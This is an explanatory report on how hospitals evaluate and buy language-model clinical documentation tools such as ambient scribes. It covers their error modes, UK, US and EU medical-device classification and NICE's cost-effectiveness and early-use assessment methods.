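# How hospitals buy language model documentation tools, and who decides what evidence is enough

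## What documentation tools do and who decides whether a hospital may use them

Clinicians write a note about almost every patient they see. Colleagues rely on the note when they next treat that patient, and where insurers pay for care, it also supports the bill. American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, seven of them on administration, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress.

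Hospitals have responded by buying documentation tools, which use a language model to draft, summarise or file clinical text. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The best-known kind of documentation tool is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the note. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls it ambient voice technology (AVT). The finished note goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main system for patient records, orders and results. British hospitals usually call this the electronic patient record.

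Regulators, assessment agencies, purchasing bodies, insurers and hospital staff may each have a say in whether a hospital can use a documentation tool, but none of them decides alone. In this report, a gatekeeper is any body whose approval, listing or refusal affects whether a hospital can use a tool. The questions a gatekeeper should ask depend on how the software works and how it fails.

### One visit through an ambient scribe

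In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman comes to an outpatient clinic with a painful knee. She has been taking ibuprofen from the pharmacy for a month. The doctor asks permission to record, starts the scribe on a phone, and talks with her for twelve minutes.

The phone records the sound. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists questions for buyers about this step, including whether the software removes interruptions and long silences. NHS England published a third version in July 2026. This filtering can remove something important. The recording also captures only what people say aloud, so it misses whatever the doctor sees or feels while bending the patient's knee unless the doctor describes it.

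Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript, and some products label each line with its speaker. A one-syllable error can reverse the meaning, as when "hypertension" becomes "hypotension". If the software attributes a daughter's words to her mother, who is the patient, the daughter's asthma may end up in the mother's history. NHS England warns that accents, regional dialects and speech impairments can reduce accuracy, so some patients will get worse transcripts than others.

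Next, the language model writes the note from the transcript, usually with a template and sometimes with extra material from the record. Some products mostly extract passages from the transcript, while others combine information into new sentences. When the model composes new sentences, it can omit or add information.

Suppose the patient mentions, while putting on her coat, that her stools have been black for a few days. In someone taking ibuprofen, that can mean a bleeding stomach. The transcript includes the remark, but the draft note covers the knee and leaves the remark out. This is an omission, meaning that clinically relevant information was available but is missing from the note.

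The same draft contains the line "No history of stomach ulcer." Nobody asked her about ulcers, and her record doesn't mention them. Notes about patients on ibuprofen often include such a line, which is presumably why a model trained on text would add one. This is a hallucination, a statement in a generated note that has no basis in the conversation or the record. In a third kind of error, the words have a source but the model changes their meaning, for example by turning "If this turns out to be gout" into a diagnosis of gout.

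The doctor now reads, corrects and approves the draft, a step called clinician review. In the invented example, the doctor is more likely to catch the line about ulcers, which is on the screen, than the missing remark about black stools, which the doctor has to remember, perhaps after seeing four more patients. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both errors easier to miss. The recording would show what was said, but GAO points out that some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts, which also limits what a hospital can check for itself. GAO found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy, so buyers have to test how often these errors happen.

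The last step is filing. The approved note reaches the EHR through a direct connection, or someone copies and pastes it. NHS England treats the direct connection as essential, partly because disconnected software makes it easier to put a note in the wrong patient's record. Once the note is filed, the next doctor will read the line about ulcers as part of the patient's history. A tool that later summarises her chart can repeat the line faithfully, since it now has a basis in the record.

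### Tools that work from the record

Some documentation tools, such as those that summarize charts, need no recording. Epic, the largest EHR vendor in the US, reported in February 2026 that clinicians were using its chart summary feature over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November figure. Discharge summary tools condense days of notes, results and drug changes from a hospital stay into a document for the patient's next doctor. Other tools draft referral letters, replies to patients' messages, or the codes that go on an insurance claim. Some products use both recordings and chart data. In March 2026 Oracle (2026), another EHR vendor, extended its scribe to emergency departments and inpatient wards, where one draft note has to cover several events and conversations.

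Clinicians have a harder time checking the output of these tools. The doctor in the knee clinic was at least present for the conversation. A doctor who asks for a summary of nine years of records has no time to read them, so has little to compare the summary with. Vendors can make checking easier by linking each point to its source note, as Epic does in its newer products. The links help doctors catch hallucinations but do very little to reveal omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link.

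### Five levels of access

It helps to sort these functions by how far each one reaches into the record, and by whether a person stands between the software and the patient. There are five levels of access:

1. The tool transcribes. It turns speech into text and stops there, as dictation software has done for years.
2. The tool drafts a note, letter or set of codes from the conversation, and a person reviews the draft.
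3. The tool drafts from the existing record, again for review. Chart and discharge summaries belong here.
4. The tool suggests diagnoses or treatment.
5. The tool files text or places orders without review.

At higher levels, each mistake has wider effects and is harder to catch, but there are not necessarily more mistakes per page. Even a level 1 transcript can be full of them. The level also bears on whether the software legally counts as a medical device. That depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states in its instructions, labelling and promotion.

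One product can work at more than one level. Since February 2026 Oracle (2026) has offered a function that drafts orders for laboratory tests, scans and prescriptions from the conversation, for the clinician to approve. If the doctor says "amoxicillin, 500 milligrams, three times a day" and the software enters it in the order form, that is level 2. But the software also uses the patient's order history and the doctor's and organisation's ordering preferences to complete the order. Where those fill in a drug or dose that nobody mentioned, the software is suggesting treatment, which is level 4. Level 5 already exists in billing, where GAO describes new coding tools that assign codes autonomously.

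Users can also move a tool up a level. NHS England warns that a clinician who types free-text instructions into a scribe may unintentionally get output beyond the tool's intended purpose. It is therefore better for a hospital to assign levels to functions than to products, and to review those levels when the functions change.

### How widely hospitals use them

Adoption figures depend heavily on what surveyors count, and the highest figures come from counting organisations. In a 2026 survey of executives at 120 US health systems, 68% reported using AI for clinical note-taking and 36% for coding, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). Adoption was clearly lower two years earlier, though the figures are not strictly comparable. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI inside the EHR, according to Becker's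 Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), an Emory University study, measured adoption by which health systems had installed a scribe from Epic's marketplace for other companies' software. It found that 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, or 62.6%, had adopted one by June 2025. This is probably an overestimate, because the study included systems still installing a scribe and counted every hospital in an adopting system as an adopter. After adjustment for other characteristics, adoption was 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones, and it was lower among hospitals with the weakest operating margins than among those with the strongest.

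The numbers are much lower when counted by doctor. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of US physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. Another use was billing codes, charts or visit notes, at 28%, up from 21%, and 28% used AI to summarize charts, up from 12%.

Adoption can look even lower when measured by notes. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a large academic health system that offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on one day in January 2025. Ten weeks later, 1,223 of them had tried it, and it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. In a survey, 90.9% of the 209 respondents said they would be disappointed to lose it, but only 22.1% of those asked replied, and clinicians who liked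 the scribe may well have been more likely to respond. Bruce's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (2026) reports 48% adoption at Stanford Health Care, where executives had expected 30%. A hospital that has adopted a scribe may therefore use it for a fifth of its visits or for far more, and its cost per note varies accordingly.

### The gatekeepers

Six kinds of gatekeeper bear on the purchase. Their powers are quite unequal.

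| Gatekeeper | Question it asks | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Device regulator (MHRA in the UK, FDA in the US) | Does the intended purpose make this a medical device, and does the evidence fit its risk class? | Registration or clearance as a device. It has no such power over software outside the definition. |
| Health technology assessment (HTA) body | Does it work, what does it cost, and should the health system adopt it? | A favourable recommendation. Hospitals can often buy regardless. |
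| Central purchaser | Does the supplier meet the entry requirements and the terms? | A place on its list or purchasing framework. |
| Hospital reviewers | Is it safe and lawful here, with these patients, staff and systems? | Local approval, and with it any authorised use. |
| Payer | Does the record support the claim? | Payment of the claim. It does not rule on the tool. |
| Auditor | Did the hospital bill and spend properly? | Usually nothing beforehand. Its findings can prompt others to act. |

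Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured review of whether a technology works, what it costs and whether a health system should adopt it. Some HTA work does not recommend for or against adoption. For example, the *2025 Watch List* (2025) from Canada's Drug Agency is meant to help decision-makers prepare, and it puts AI for notetaking first among the technologies the agency expects to matter.

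A listing can also be weaker evidence than it seems. NHS England's national registry of AVT suppliers relies on self-certification, meaning that suppliers declare they meet the requirements without independent testing. NHS England checks that each submission is complete but does not endorse any supplier. It expects each hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Most of the scrutiny therefore falls to the hospital's reviewers, who may have less time and expertise for it than any of the national bodies.

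Payers and auditors get involved late, and their role is unsettled. An AI scribe that records more diagnoses can raise a hospital's revenue per visit, either because the old notes were incomplete or because the new ones overstate the patient's condition. GAO says it is an open question how federal agencies and insurers can oversee the tools well enough to ensure proper payment.

This process applies only if someone asks for approval. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it, but Canada's Drug Agency notes that clinicians sometimes use readily available tools such as ChatGPT without their employer's approval.

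### Buying an add-on or switching on a feature

A hospital can buy a scribe from a separate company, such as Abridge or Microsoft, and connect it to the EHR, or it can switch on a scribe feature in the EHR it already owns. NHS England advises buyers to treat these as separate markets.

The second route opened to many more hospitals in February 2026, when Epic released AI Charting, a scribe built into its own software that drafts the note and queues up orders. Epic holds about 42% of the US hospital market, and an Epic spokesperson said 85% of its customers were already using some of its generative AI (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's AI scribe goes live*). Health systems prefer to buy from platforms they already use, according to Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026). Hospitals have also turned to their existing vendors for predictive AI, software that estimates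 such things as a patient's risk of deteriorating. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71% of hospitals used it in 2024, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 80% took models from their EHR vendor.

Built-in scribes are attractive partly because they are safer: the right patient's chart is already open, and nobody has to paste anything. But adopting one this way can bypass several checks. If the existing contract covers new functions, there is no tender, and the central purchaser never sees the product. An HTA report may go unread, because hospitals tend to look for one when deciding whether to spend money, and turning on a new setting in an old system may not feel like spending. The most serious loss is review by the hospital's own staff. In many organisations a purchase request prompts that review, whereas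 an upgrade can pass through the IT department as routine maintenance.

*Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) describes Ergo Visit as an Epic tool that "guides clinicians through outpatient visits". It summarises the chart, drafts the note and prepares orders. According to Epic, Ochsner Health in Louisiana moved a planned system upgrade by three weeks to get the tool sooner, and four clinicians began using it on 3 August 2026. Ochsner may have reviewed the tool closely, but the date depended on the upgrade, and a less careful hospital could receive the same functions on the same schedule with no review.

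Some checks apply whether a hospital buys a new product or gets a new function in one it already has. Device law depends on the software's intended purpose, and payers see the claims either way. In England the hospital also keeps its own duties, since NHS England's guidance covers both cases. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to notice the new function and treat using it as a decision.

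Without that, the evidence comes mostly from the vendor. Epic told Healthcare Dive that it had tested AI Charting extensively with clinicians, and that clinicians must review drafts and suggested orders before they go through. Epic and its customers also track how many changes clinicians make to the drafts. That number is hard to interpret, because a clinician who changes nothing may have received a perfect draft or may not have read it.

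## Deciding whether the product is a medical device

Before a hospital compares documentation tools on accuracy or price, it should find out whether the law treats each one as a medical device. Manufacturers of medical devices have duties to a regulator, and an outside body must examine riskier devices before anyone can sell them. A tool that isn't a device may reach the hospital without any outside scrutiny.

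In Great Britain, a tool is a medical device under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 if its intended purpose includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. A buyer therefore decides mostly by reading what the manufacturer has written about that purpose.

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on how it applies this test to scribes and related tools. Under the guidance, a tool does not become a device just because clinicians use it in a hospital or because it contains a language model. A manufacturer also cannot avoid regulation by printing "this product is not for diagnosis" on the label if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on its website or in a sales presentation.

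The MHRA distinguishes documenting care from giving it. Software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts may help them choose a treatment, but the MHRA says this does not give the software a medical purpose, because it is meant to document the meeting. The MHRA reasons the same way about consultations, so software that drafts a note is not a device merely because the note is very important to a patient's care.

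### The MHRA's nine examples

The guidance gives nine illustrative products. The levels of access in this table are not the MHRA's.

| Example | What the product does | Level of access | Device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation | 1 | No |
| 2 | Summarises the consultation for review | 2 | No |
| 3 | Sorts information into fields such as problem and medication lists, for the clinician to confirm | 2 | No |
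| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms spoken aloud | 2 | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter, using the record as well as the conversation | 3 | No |
| 6 | Summarises, with optional "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Does the same as example 2, but the manufacturer claims it guides diagnosis | 2 | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts, chooses tests and orders them, all without review | 5 | Yes |
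| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | 4 | Yes |

Examples 2 and 7 describe identical software, which summarises a conversation for the clinician to edit. It is not a device in example 2, because the manufacturer sells it as help with paperwork. It is a device in example 7, because the manufacturer advertises it as a tool that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" and leads to better results for patients. A buyer can't settle the question by watching a demonstration, because a single marketing claim can change the answer. If a vendor's instructions describe an administrative tool while its sales team promises better diagnoses, the vendor is either selling an unregistered device or making a claim it should withdraw.

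Example 5 covers discharge summaries and letters. The tool may pull information from the patient's record, provided the manufacturer does not intend it to derive or recommend anything new. The MHRA puts this tool in the same category as a plain transcript because its purpose is still documentation. Of all the examples, this one's category fits the risk to patients least well. A doctor checking a discharge summary may have to compare it with a week of notes, and a summary that fails to mention that a blood thinner was stopped could do serious harm.

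The examples have narrow conditions that a buyer should read closely. The coding tool in example 4 stays outside device law because it matches codes to words that someone said. If the doctor in the knee clinic says "gout", the tool may offer the code for gout. If nobody says it and the tool infers gout from a description of a red, swollen toe, it no longer fits the example. For drafting orders, example 3 lets a tool place information from the consultation in an order set for the clinician to confirm. This seems to cover "amoxicillin, 500 milligrams, three times a day" when the doctor has said all of it. None of the examples covers a tool that fills in a missing dose from the doctor's past habits, so a hospital should ask the vendor for its reasoning.

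In example 6, the manufacturer describes its product as an administrative tool and adds disclaimers, but lets users regenerate the summary with "insights" that can include diagnoses or treatments. An on-screen warning says the feature is not meant to replace traditional diagnosis. The MHRA still counts the product as a medical device, because the manufacturer built the feature and discusses it in its sales material.

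The tool in example 8 files transcripts and orders tests without review. The MHRA calls it a device, but gives no example of a tool that only files transcripts without review. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, concludes that such a tool would probably be a device too, because it is hard to describe software as merely assisting with an administrative task when nobody checks the text. A hospital considering automatic filing should therefore get the manufacturer's position on whether the tool is a device in writing.

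Language models complicate this decision because they can often do things their manufacturer never advertised. A clinician might type "list the likely causes" into a scribe sold only for summaries and get a list. The MHRA says that misuse by users and unintended outputs don't by themselves create a new intended purpose. But it expects manufacturers to design the product to behave consistently with its stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect of it. The consequences of not doing so are less clear. Bristows suggests that the MHRA might treat a failure to limit the product as an implied medical claim, which would make the product a device. Alternatively, the manufacturer might breach DCB0129, the NHS standard that requires makers of health software to manage clinical risk, and so be unable to supply the NHS.

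### What device status brings, and what a buyer loses without it

A product that counts as a medical device must be registered with the MHRA, given a risk class and monitored after sale (post-market surveillance), according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents through the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for reporting harm from medicines and devices.

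A device's risk class determines whether anyone outside the company must examine it. The classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. The manufacturer of a class I device like this one declares that it has met the rules and then registers the product. From class IIa upwards, an approved body, an independent organisation designated to check devices, must certify the product. The MHRA puts software in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". That covers software that makes a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for one, and software whose manufacturer claims that it can support a clinician's diagnostic work.

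That last condition matters for scribes because a claim that a scribe guides diagnosis is very close to a claim that it supports diagnostic work, though the MHRA doesn't give a class for example 7. The brochure claim that makes the scribe a medical device might therefore also mean that it needs outside certification. A tool that estimates the probability of a disease can also be in class IIa if the manufacturer intends clinicians to rely on the figure when deciding on treatment.

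When a tool falls outside device law, the buyer has no register entry to look up, and the manufacturer has no legal duty under device law to monitor the product or report serious incidents. The MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device, as Bristows points out, so its expectations about good design are only advice to those vendors. The buyer still has DCB0129, data protection law and whatever it negotiates in the contract.

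Incident reporting may be the most serious loss, because the functions outside device law already produce harmful errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One patient read in a summary that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, when the test result said "null demyelination". Another scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. These individual reports don't show how often scribes make such mistakes, but each is an error of transcribing or summarising, and patients were often the ones who noticed.

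In 2025 the MHRA strongly encouraged people to report suspected scribe inaccuracies through the Yellow Card scheme, according to Pulse (2025), a magazine for general practitioners. If a tool is not a device, a hospital can no longer assume that the manufacturer will pass such reports to a regulator. The hospital needs its own way to collect error reports and a contract that requires the vendor to investigate them.

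### How the NHS position changed

The NHS had previously taken a much stricter view. Bristows traces the confusion to February 2025, when the MHRA published ambiguous guidance on digital mental health products. NHS England's guidance on scribes followed, and in effect treated every AVT product as a medical device. On 9 June 2025 the NHS's national chief clinical information officer told organisations to immediately stop using tools that did not meet NHS standards, and warned that clinicians could be personally liable for harm. PharmiWeb reported that vendors then hurried to register their products as class I devices.

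NHS England wrote the requirement into its national supplier list. Its October notice said suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation" (NHS England, 2025). The word "accreditation" suggests more than class I provides, since the manufacturer vouches for its own product. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint that reviewed roughly 120 scribe products, found that only nine vendors had explicitly claimed class I status. The researchers could confirm six of the nine on the MHRA's register.

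The July 2026 guidance removed the legal reason for the requirement, at least for tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for review. NHS England took its own explanation of device law out of its guidance and updated the relevant sections to match the MHRA's. It told hospitals about the change the same day in a letter signed jointly with the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells trusts that they must still check whether their chosen product needs device certification, and that they remain responsible for deploying it safely.

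It is less certain whether the supplier list itself still requires registration. Bird & Bird, whose analysis takes the July guidance into account, says listed suppliers will "generally" need to register their products as medical devices. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier about a product's device status rather than treat a listing as proof of it.

Trusts can also set stricter terms than the law does. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, says in its position statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that they are free to make device classification a condition of purchase. This may not work well in practice, because device status follows from the intended purpose, and a vendor whose product only summarises would have to give it a medical purpose to qualify. A trust would usually find it simpler to put what it wants from device status, such as incident reporting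 and evidence of testing, in the contract.

### The physicians' objections

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians, objected to the new guidance on three main grounds. First, it says that scribes select what is important enough to include in a summary, rather than only recording, and it calls them "inference machines" whose judgements about relevance can influence clinical decisions. Second, it says that regulators may treat similar technologies differently depending on how companies market them, because the manufacturer's stated purpose carries so much weight. Third, it says that clinicians and trusts will bear more of the responsibility when a tool outside device law makes a harmful mistake.

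The MHRA published its case with the guidance, so it was not responding to the college. Tallon said the aim was to remove ambiguity and speed up the use of lower-risk tools that reduce administrative work, and that regulatory protections would still apply wherever a product supports diagnosis or treatment, according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*. techUK argues along similar lines in its statement, which does not mention the college either. It calls device classification for these tools a cautionary, interim position and says that identical requirements for a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm would be disproportionate.

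The college's first point is right about the technology. When the software left the patient's black stools out of the draft note from the knee clinic, it in effect judged them irrelevant. But the MHRA doesn't need to dispute this, because the legal test is what the manufacturer intends the product for, not how much judgement the product exercises. The college disagrees with the law itself, and only new legislation or a much broader reading of "intended purpose" would satisfy the college.

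The second point is also correct, and the MHRA's examples 2 and 7 illustrate it most clearly. Still, the rule lets a buyer hold a company to its claims, and it discourages vendors from promising clinical benefits they haven't shown. The drawback is that a cautious vendor and a careless one can sell equally unreliable scribes, and neither has to answer to the regulator as long as its marketing is modest.

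The third objection is probably weaker than it seems. Clinicians already carried most of this responsibility, as the 2025 warning about personal liability shows, and class I registration did not involve an outside test of the notes. In June 2026, before the MHRA published its guidance, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, warned that clinicians and the NHS could face claims over AI mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026). The July guidance did remove the manufacturer's duty to monitor its product and report incidents, which might have mattered a great deal once thousands of clinicians were using the same software.

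BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the ruling depends on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products nobody has trained them to assess. Whether a clinician's review is enough protection depends on the level of access, and the answer differs for a transcript and a chart summary.

The MHRA may still change which products it counts as medical devices. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body the MHRA set up to advise the government, published its final report in September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October (UK government, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, is also looking into hospitals' use of scribes.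 The law firm Mills & Reeve says that investigation was announced on 6 August.

### The United States

US law also begins with intended use, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, claims and scheduling. Another covers software that stores or displays electronic patient records equivalent to a paper chart, provided, among other conditions, that it is not meant to interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment.

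Vendors generally treat their scribes as outside device law, but the exclusions for administrative functions and patient records fit scribes only loosely. The list of administrative functions doesn't mention clinical notes, and the patient record exclusion concerns software that stores or displays a chart, whereas a scribe writes part of one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also bring an excluded patient record function back under device law if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

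Tools at level 4 depend on a third exclusion, for clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

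The FDA revised *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance on this exclusion, in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

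A scribe that suggests a treatment and shows its reasoning could therefore avoid device regulation in the United States, but in Britain the MHRA makes no such exception for the "insights" in example 6. So a British hospital shouldn't accept an American vendor's assurance that its product is not a device, and an American hospital shouldn't assume that the FDA has reviewed a tool that suggests treatments.

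### The European Union

Whether a product is a device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. EU guidance on software, last revised in 2025, says that a program is not a device if all it does is store, archive or transmit data or perform simple searches. A scribe that composes a summary does more than that, so its status depends on whether its intended purpose is medical.

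Whether a product counts as a medical device has larger consequences in the EU than in Britain. The EU's classification rule for software puts a program in class IIa or higher if it provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so an outside organisation, called a notified body, must certify it. The manufacturer of a scribe that counted as a device for this reason could not rely on its own declaration.

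Bristows notes that there is no definitive EU guidance on whether scribes are medical devices, despite longstanding rumours that an EU committee is considering an example referred by Norway's regulator. The lack of guidance also affects Northern Ireland, which follows the EU regulation, so a hospital in Belfast can't rely on the MHRA's nine examples.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for some devices. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs certification by a notified body. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A scribe that is not a device would not be high-risk by this route.

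Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028, and in December it proposed changes to the device regulation, including the software classification rule. A hospital signing a multi-year contract should check which dates and rules are in force when it signs, and make the vendor responsible for meeting requirements that take effect later.

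### A short procedure for buyers

A hospital can do most of this work in an afternoon, provided someone has the job of doing it.

1. **Read the instructions and the sales material.** Collect the instructions for use, the labelling, the website, the slides and any written answers from the sales team, and keep dated copies. Mark every claim about diagnosis, treatment or patient outcomes.
2. **List every function.** Include optional features and those that are switched off. Give each one a level of access and compare it with the nearest MHRA example, or with the local rules outside Great Britain. During the demonstration, ask the tool for a diagnosis and see whether it gives one.
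3. **Ask for the manufacturer's position in writing.** If the product is a device, ask for its class, its registration and, from class IIa, its certificate. Look up the register entry under the company's legal name. If the vendor says it is not a device, ask which functions it considered.
4. **Repeat the check at each new feature.** The MHRA expects manufacturers to reassess their products with every change, and NHS England expects trusts to review any change that might alter a product's status. The contract should require notice before the vendor adds a function or updates the model, and should let the hospital keep the new function switched off until someone has repeated the first three steps.

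## What health technology assessment asks of software

Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies judge whether a tool is worth buying, which its device status doesn't establish. In England, this is the job of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Its decisions on medicines get the most attention, but its HealthTech programme covers diagnostics, medical devices and software, including AI. Agencies elsewhere follow broadly the same stages of assessment.

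### From suggestion to recommendation

NICE first chooses its topics. Companies, medical colleges and others can suggest them, and a prioritisation board decides which to take up. In a paper for its March board meeting, NICE (2026) reported that only 6% of the health technologies suggested this way had gone on to guidance development.

Next, NICE staff write the scope, which typically takes about ten weeks. Under the programme manual, which NICE (2025) last updated in December, the scope defines the use under assessment, the patients, the outcomes that matter and any changes the service would have to make. An assessor can test a use such as "drafting outpatient letters from recorded consultations, for the consultant to review", but not one as broad as "AI in outpatient clinics".

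The scope also names the comparator, the care that the product would replace or add to. This is normally established NHS practice, and it can be no activity at all. The choice can decide the result, because a scribe that saves a lot of time for a doctor who types may save almost none for one who dictates to a good secretary. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, a report that NICE commissioned from its methods advisers, argue that comparators are particularly hard to choose for AI tools because they often rearrange who does what instead of replacing one task.

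Assessors, often an outside academic team, then review the evidence and usually build an economic model, which takes 12 to 30 weeks. They search the literature and ask companies for studies, including unpublished ones. NICE doesn't always expect a randomised trial. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, its principal scientific adviser for AI, has said that people want "robust evidence, comparing AI to ground truth", according to Medtech Insight's *Companies Must Establish A 'Realistic Value Proposition' For AI Products, NICE Says*. Ground truth is the right answer, established independently of the software. For software that looks for fractures, a later scan can supply it. A clinical note has no single right answer, because two good doctors would write up the same consultation differently.

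Finally, a committee weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under the draft methods that NICE put out for consultation in 2025, the committee has four choices. The NHS can use the product, can use it while the company gathers more evidence, should wait for more research, or should not use it.

### Cost per unit of health

To compare a heart test with a depression app, assessors need a common unit of benefit. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long people live with how well they live. One year in full health is one QALY. A year in health that people rate half as good is 0.5 QALYs, and so is six months in full health.

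Assessors then calculate the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost of each extra QALY:

ICER = (cost with the product − cost without it) ÷ (QALYs with the product − QALYs without it)

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of heart failure in routine heart tracings. Among 1,000 breathless patients, 100 have heart failure. Doctors find 70 of them without the software and 80 with it. The ten additional patients start treatment sooner and gain 0.4 QALYs each, so the software produces 4 QALYs. In this invented example, it also adds these costs:

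| Added cost per 1,000 patients | Amount |
|---|---|
| Software, at £40 a patient | £40,000 |
| 60 scans after false alarms, at £300 each | £18,000 |
| Treatment for 10 more patients, at £3,000 each | £30,000 |
| Total | £88,000 |

Dividing £88,000 by 4 gives an ICER of £22,000 per QALY.

Whether that is good value depends on a threshold. Under the draft HealthTech methods, NICE generally accepts products that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and the committee needs an increasingly strong case as the cost rises towards £30,000 and beyond. NICE (2026) announced in April that the range for technology appraisals, its process for medicines, had risen to £25,000–£35,000 after a government decision. The announcement doesn't mention HealthTech guidance. The heart software would pass easily under the new range but would need some justification under the old one.

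Studies of the software's accuracy aren't enough to calculate the £22,000 ICER. They measure how many more cases doctors find, but the 0.4 QALYs have to come from separate research on early treatment. NICE calls this a linked evidence approach, and assessors use it for most diagnostic products because few have trials that follow patients from test to outcome. The result is only as reliable as the weakest evidence behind it. If early treatment gives each patient 0.3 QALYs instead of 0.4, the ICER rises to about £29,300.

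NICE also has a simpler method, cost comparison, for products that are about as good for patients as existing care. Assessors compare only the costs, and the committee generally accepts a product that saves money or breaks even. The draft methods suggest cost comparison for technologies that are likely to benefit only the health system, a description that seems to fit scribes closely.

### Conditional approval for early use

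New software rarely has enough evidence for a full assessment, so NICE offers a faster route called early-use guidance, formerly early value assessment. According to NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, the committee considers whether a product could plausibly meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it now. If so, hospitals can use it with core NHS funding while the company collects evidence, normally for up to three years. NICE publishes a plan listing the evidence gaps the company has to fill. It checks progress after six months, at one year, and annually after that, and can withdraw the recommendation if the company stops cooperating.

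NICE's early value assessment is quick, taking about six months from scoping to publication, but its conditions are hard to enforce. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), whose group at the University of Exeter has produced five of the assessment reports, found in *NICE's early value assessment* that there are no agreed quality standards for the data companies collect. They also found no clear penalty for collecting it badly, beyond a greater risk of a negative recommendation later. Noncompliance has been widespread in similar agreements for medicines, and the group fears a repeat. The assessments are also lighter. Johnson, Orozco-Leal and colleagues (2025), in *Methods used in early value assessments for NICE*, reviewed 17 early reports and found that only seven included or planned a formal appraisal of the quality of the studies.

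Early use has become NICE's normal route for evaluating AI and other digital products. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues reviewed NICE's guidance on these products since 2010 in a November 2026 conference abstract, *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*. They found 33 evaluations covering 236 technologies, and 28 of the evaluations used the early-use process. NICE had published 27 of the 33, and 23 of those recommended conditional or routine access to at least some of the products.

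The approval rate is high for products with such limited evidence. The most common gap that NICE classed as essential was in effectiveness data, found in 15 evaluations (56%). Either the product had not been compared with standard care, or the studies were too short. The reviewers all work at NICE and only describe its output, so the abstract does not show whether the approvals were sound.

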